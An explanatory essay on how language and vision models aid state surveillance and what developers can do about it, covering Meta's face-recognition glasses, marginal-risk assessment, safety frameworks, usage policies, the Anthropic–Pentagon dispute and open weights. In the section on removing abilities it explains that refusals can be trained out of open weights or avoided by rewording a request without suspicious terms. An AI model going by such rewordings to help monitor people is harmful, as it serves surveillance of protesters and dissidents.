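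Bosworth said in July that Meta was still exploring the feature. His main example was blind people who want to know which of their acquaintances are in the room, and he said they were not asking for a central database of faces (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). A Meta patent published in August describes glasses that identify people and make a highlight reel of the wearer's evening (Cox, 2026, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*). Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent is weak evidence of Meta's plans.

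The size of the gallery, the set of faces a system searches, matters most. Recognising a wearer's Facebook friends means comparing a face with a few hundred others. Meta has also considered including strangers with public accounts on sites such as Instagram, which would be much closer to FindFace. People familiar with the plans said it would not be a universal search tool. In 2024, two Harvard students identified strangers on the Boston subway by combining Meta's glasses with PimEyes. Meta's own feature would mainly make this easier and more common, since its manufacturing partner sold more than seven million pairs of glasses in 2025. There is no documented police use of the feature.

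### How much does one more release add?

The students' experiment shows why marginal risk matters, since they could have identified strangers with PimEyes and an ordinary phone camera. Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment of marginal risk into steps. An evaluator has to describe the threat, find out how large the risk already is and what defences exist, and then look for evidence that the model increases the risk. Finally, the evaluator has to ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, and state the uncertainties.

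Suppose a security agency wants to find every protest announcement among a million posts a day, and one employee can read 2,000 a day. Without software, the agency needs 500 readers. If a developer releases a language model that sets aside 99% of the posts, 10,000 remain, which five people can read. If another developer then releases a model that sets aside 99.5%, the agency needs two or three readers, so the second release replaces about two people, compared with 495 for the first.

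Judging releases one at a time can miss small improvements that eventually add up to a much better system, because each later developer can truthfully say that its model added little. It also places more responsibility on the first company to release a capability than on those that follow. Google was in roughly that position with face search in 2011.

Chinese police already have Qwen and DeepSeek, so another small model that reads and summarises Chinese posts adds almost nothing to what they can do. They could gain a good deal from a model that understood Uyghur much better, identified anonymous writers more reliably, or could follow a person through hours of video. A developer measuring marginal risk should therefore compare its model on these abilities with the best one that anyone can already download.

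Surveillance is harder to defend against than some other kinds of misuse. When a model finds a flaw in a program, its developers can fix it. When a model lets the police search people's public posts, those people have no equivalent fix, because the police may already have the posts on file. They can post less in future, but that is one of the harms surveillance causes.

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act.

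President Biden had requested the study in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. That July, the Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* encouraged open models and left the decision to release them to developers. Federal policy moved from monitoring open models for signs of danger to promoting them, though the plan kept a role for government in testing advanced models for national security risks.

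### What the companies' safety frameworks measure

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which commit them to extra precautions if a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. None of the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had in force at the end of 2025 set a threshold for surveillance.

| Developer | Main capabilities with thresholds at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
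| Anthropic | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating AI research |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automating AI research |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires each of its risk categories to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, with harm that is either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Surveillance fits these criteria poorly because its harm usually builds up over years, and police rather than the model inflict most of it. It is also hard to say how many of the people detained in Xinjiang would have stayed free if the software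 had been worse.

These are understandable reasons for treating surveillance differently from a biological weapon, but they leave developers with no agreed point at which to stop and assess it. *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (The Strategist, 2025), by the researchers behind the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's report on Chinese AI, objects to this narrow idea of safety. It calls on democratic governments to make human rights a key part of AI safety and to restrict exports of surveillance technology.

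A threshold would be feasible for at least one ability, linking accounts. Before a release, a developer could run the same account-linking test that a regulator might use. If the model did much better than existing open models, the developer could keep it on its servers and watch for people who use it to link accounts. A threshold for reading and summarising makes less sense, because every useful model would exceed it.

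### Can a developer remove the ability?

Another option is to remove a dangerous ability before publishing the weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried this with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro by excluding cyberattack material from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%, so the exclusion cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

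Hacking material is easier to leave out than surveillance material, because attack code and instructions for breaking into computers are fairly distinctive and engineers can search for them. The model still scored 81%, probably because its general programming skill let it work out much of what was missing.

Surveillance requires almost no skills beyond a model's general ones. To list the posts that announce a demonstration, a model has to understand the posts, recognise an announcement and write down the time and place, just as it would to find concert dates. It can do this without being trained on police manuals. A journalist covering the protest might give it the same instruction. Removing this ability would also make the model unable to summarise an email.

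A developer can train the model to refuse requests that mention dissidents or police. This works better on hosted models, because users of open weights can train the refusals away. But users of either type of model can avoid a refusal by leaving out the suspicious words. For example, an officer can ask for "posts about gatherings in the main square on Saturday" without explaining why.

Some narrower abilities are easier to limit. A vision-language model doesn't need to recognise private people's faces, so a developer can leave photos labelled with their names out of the training data and train the model not to identify anyone. But a police force could still connect it to separate face recognition software. Leaving out Uyghur and Tibetan text would make a model worse at monitoring those languages, but also less useful to people who speak them, many of whom commercial models already serve poorly.

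### Usage policies and licences

Since developers can't remove most of these abilities, they rely on rules about what customers may do. These are use-based controls written by companies instead of governments. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, ban building face recognition databases without people's consent, live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, and monitoring or profiling people without authorisation.

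A company that hosts its model can enforce such rules with refusals, automatic searches for suspicious requests, and human investigators. Its main sanction is to close the account. Enforcement has limits even when it works. For example, ChatGPT refused to help plan the smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but somebody still carried it out.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also contains a usage policy, which forbids espionage and the processing of sensitive personal information without the rights or consent that the law requires. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the policy and demand that they delete the model. To enforce this, it has to identify them and find a court that will act against them. A Chinese court is unlikely to order Chinese police to delete their software at the request of an American company.

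In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not recall the model. Other developers don't try to restrict how their models are used. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people use the model for any purpose, so a police force that runs R1 doesn't break its terms.

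### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most important test so far of a usage policy on surveillance concerns an American customer, the Defense Department. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security agencies but still prohibited using its Claude models for "mass surveillance of Americans" and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and it refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

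On March 3, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, which reached different conclusions.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that designating the company a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, but the Pentagon could not tell other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or bar military contractors from unrelated business with it, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying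 Claude*.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a 2018 law on supply chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic for its views on regulation.

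Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Washington designation stands unless the court agrees.

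The government can reasonably argue that voters can remove a president but not a software supplier, and that an army has good reason to avoid tools that may refuse an order during an operation. But "lawful" is a weak limit on surveillance in the United States, where agencies have bought phone location data without a warrant. If Congress prohibited such purchases, a company's contract would matter less.

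Anthropic's term protected Americans, but not foreigners, from mass surveillance. It also applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon could buy from a supplier with looser terms or run an open model, which has no supplier to object. The dispute shows that a developer that hosts its own model can refuse a powerful government, though refusing may hurt it considerably, but it is no evidence that refusing prevents the surveillance.

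### The case for open models

Outside researchers can test an open-weight model for political censorship or bias without its developer's permission, and the developer can't quietly change it between tests. The Strategist recommends that democracies prioritize open and inspectable systems and protect the researchers who test them from lawsuits and other threats. A developer can publish a model's weights and still keep the training data secret, but access to the weights allows far more scrutiny than access through a chat window.

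Open models can give dissidents more privacy. Someone in China who uses ChatGPT has to get around OpenAI's block, and their conversations are stored on the company's servers. Llama 3.1 8B works offline, so an activist could use it to translate a foreign report or summarise a new law without the developer or an internet provider seeing the request. Chinese open models are just as private but often censor political subjects, so an American one may be more useful.

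The police still gain more than activists from models that can read text with little human effort. An activist may have a few dozen documents to read, whereas a security agency has millions of posts and the computers to process them. Both benefit when a model is released, but only the agency can combine the model with identity records and the power to arrest people.

The strongest argument for openness is that Chinese developers already publish capable models. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026, and in December the model led open-weight models on a progress index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If American companies stopped publishing weights, police in China and elsewhere would lose little, but dissidents and researchers would have fewer alternatives to Chinese models.

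This argument is weaker for abilities that no open model has yet. A developer could first offer a new model only on its own servers, study how people misuse it, and publish the weights once comparable models are openly available elsewhere. The delay might be only a few months, but it would give investigators a chance to see surveillance projects that would otherwise start on somebody's own computer.
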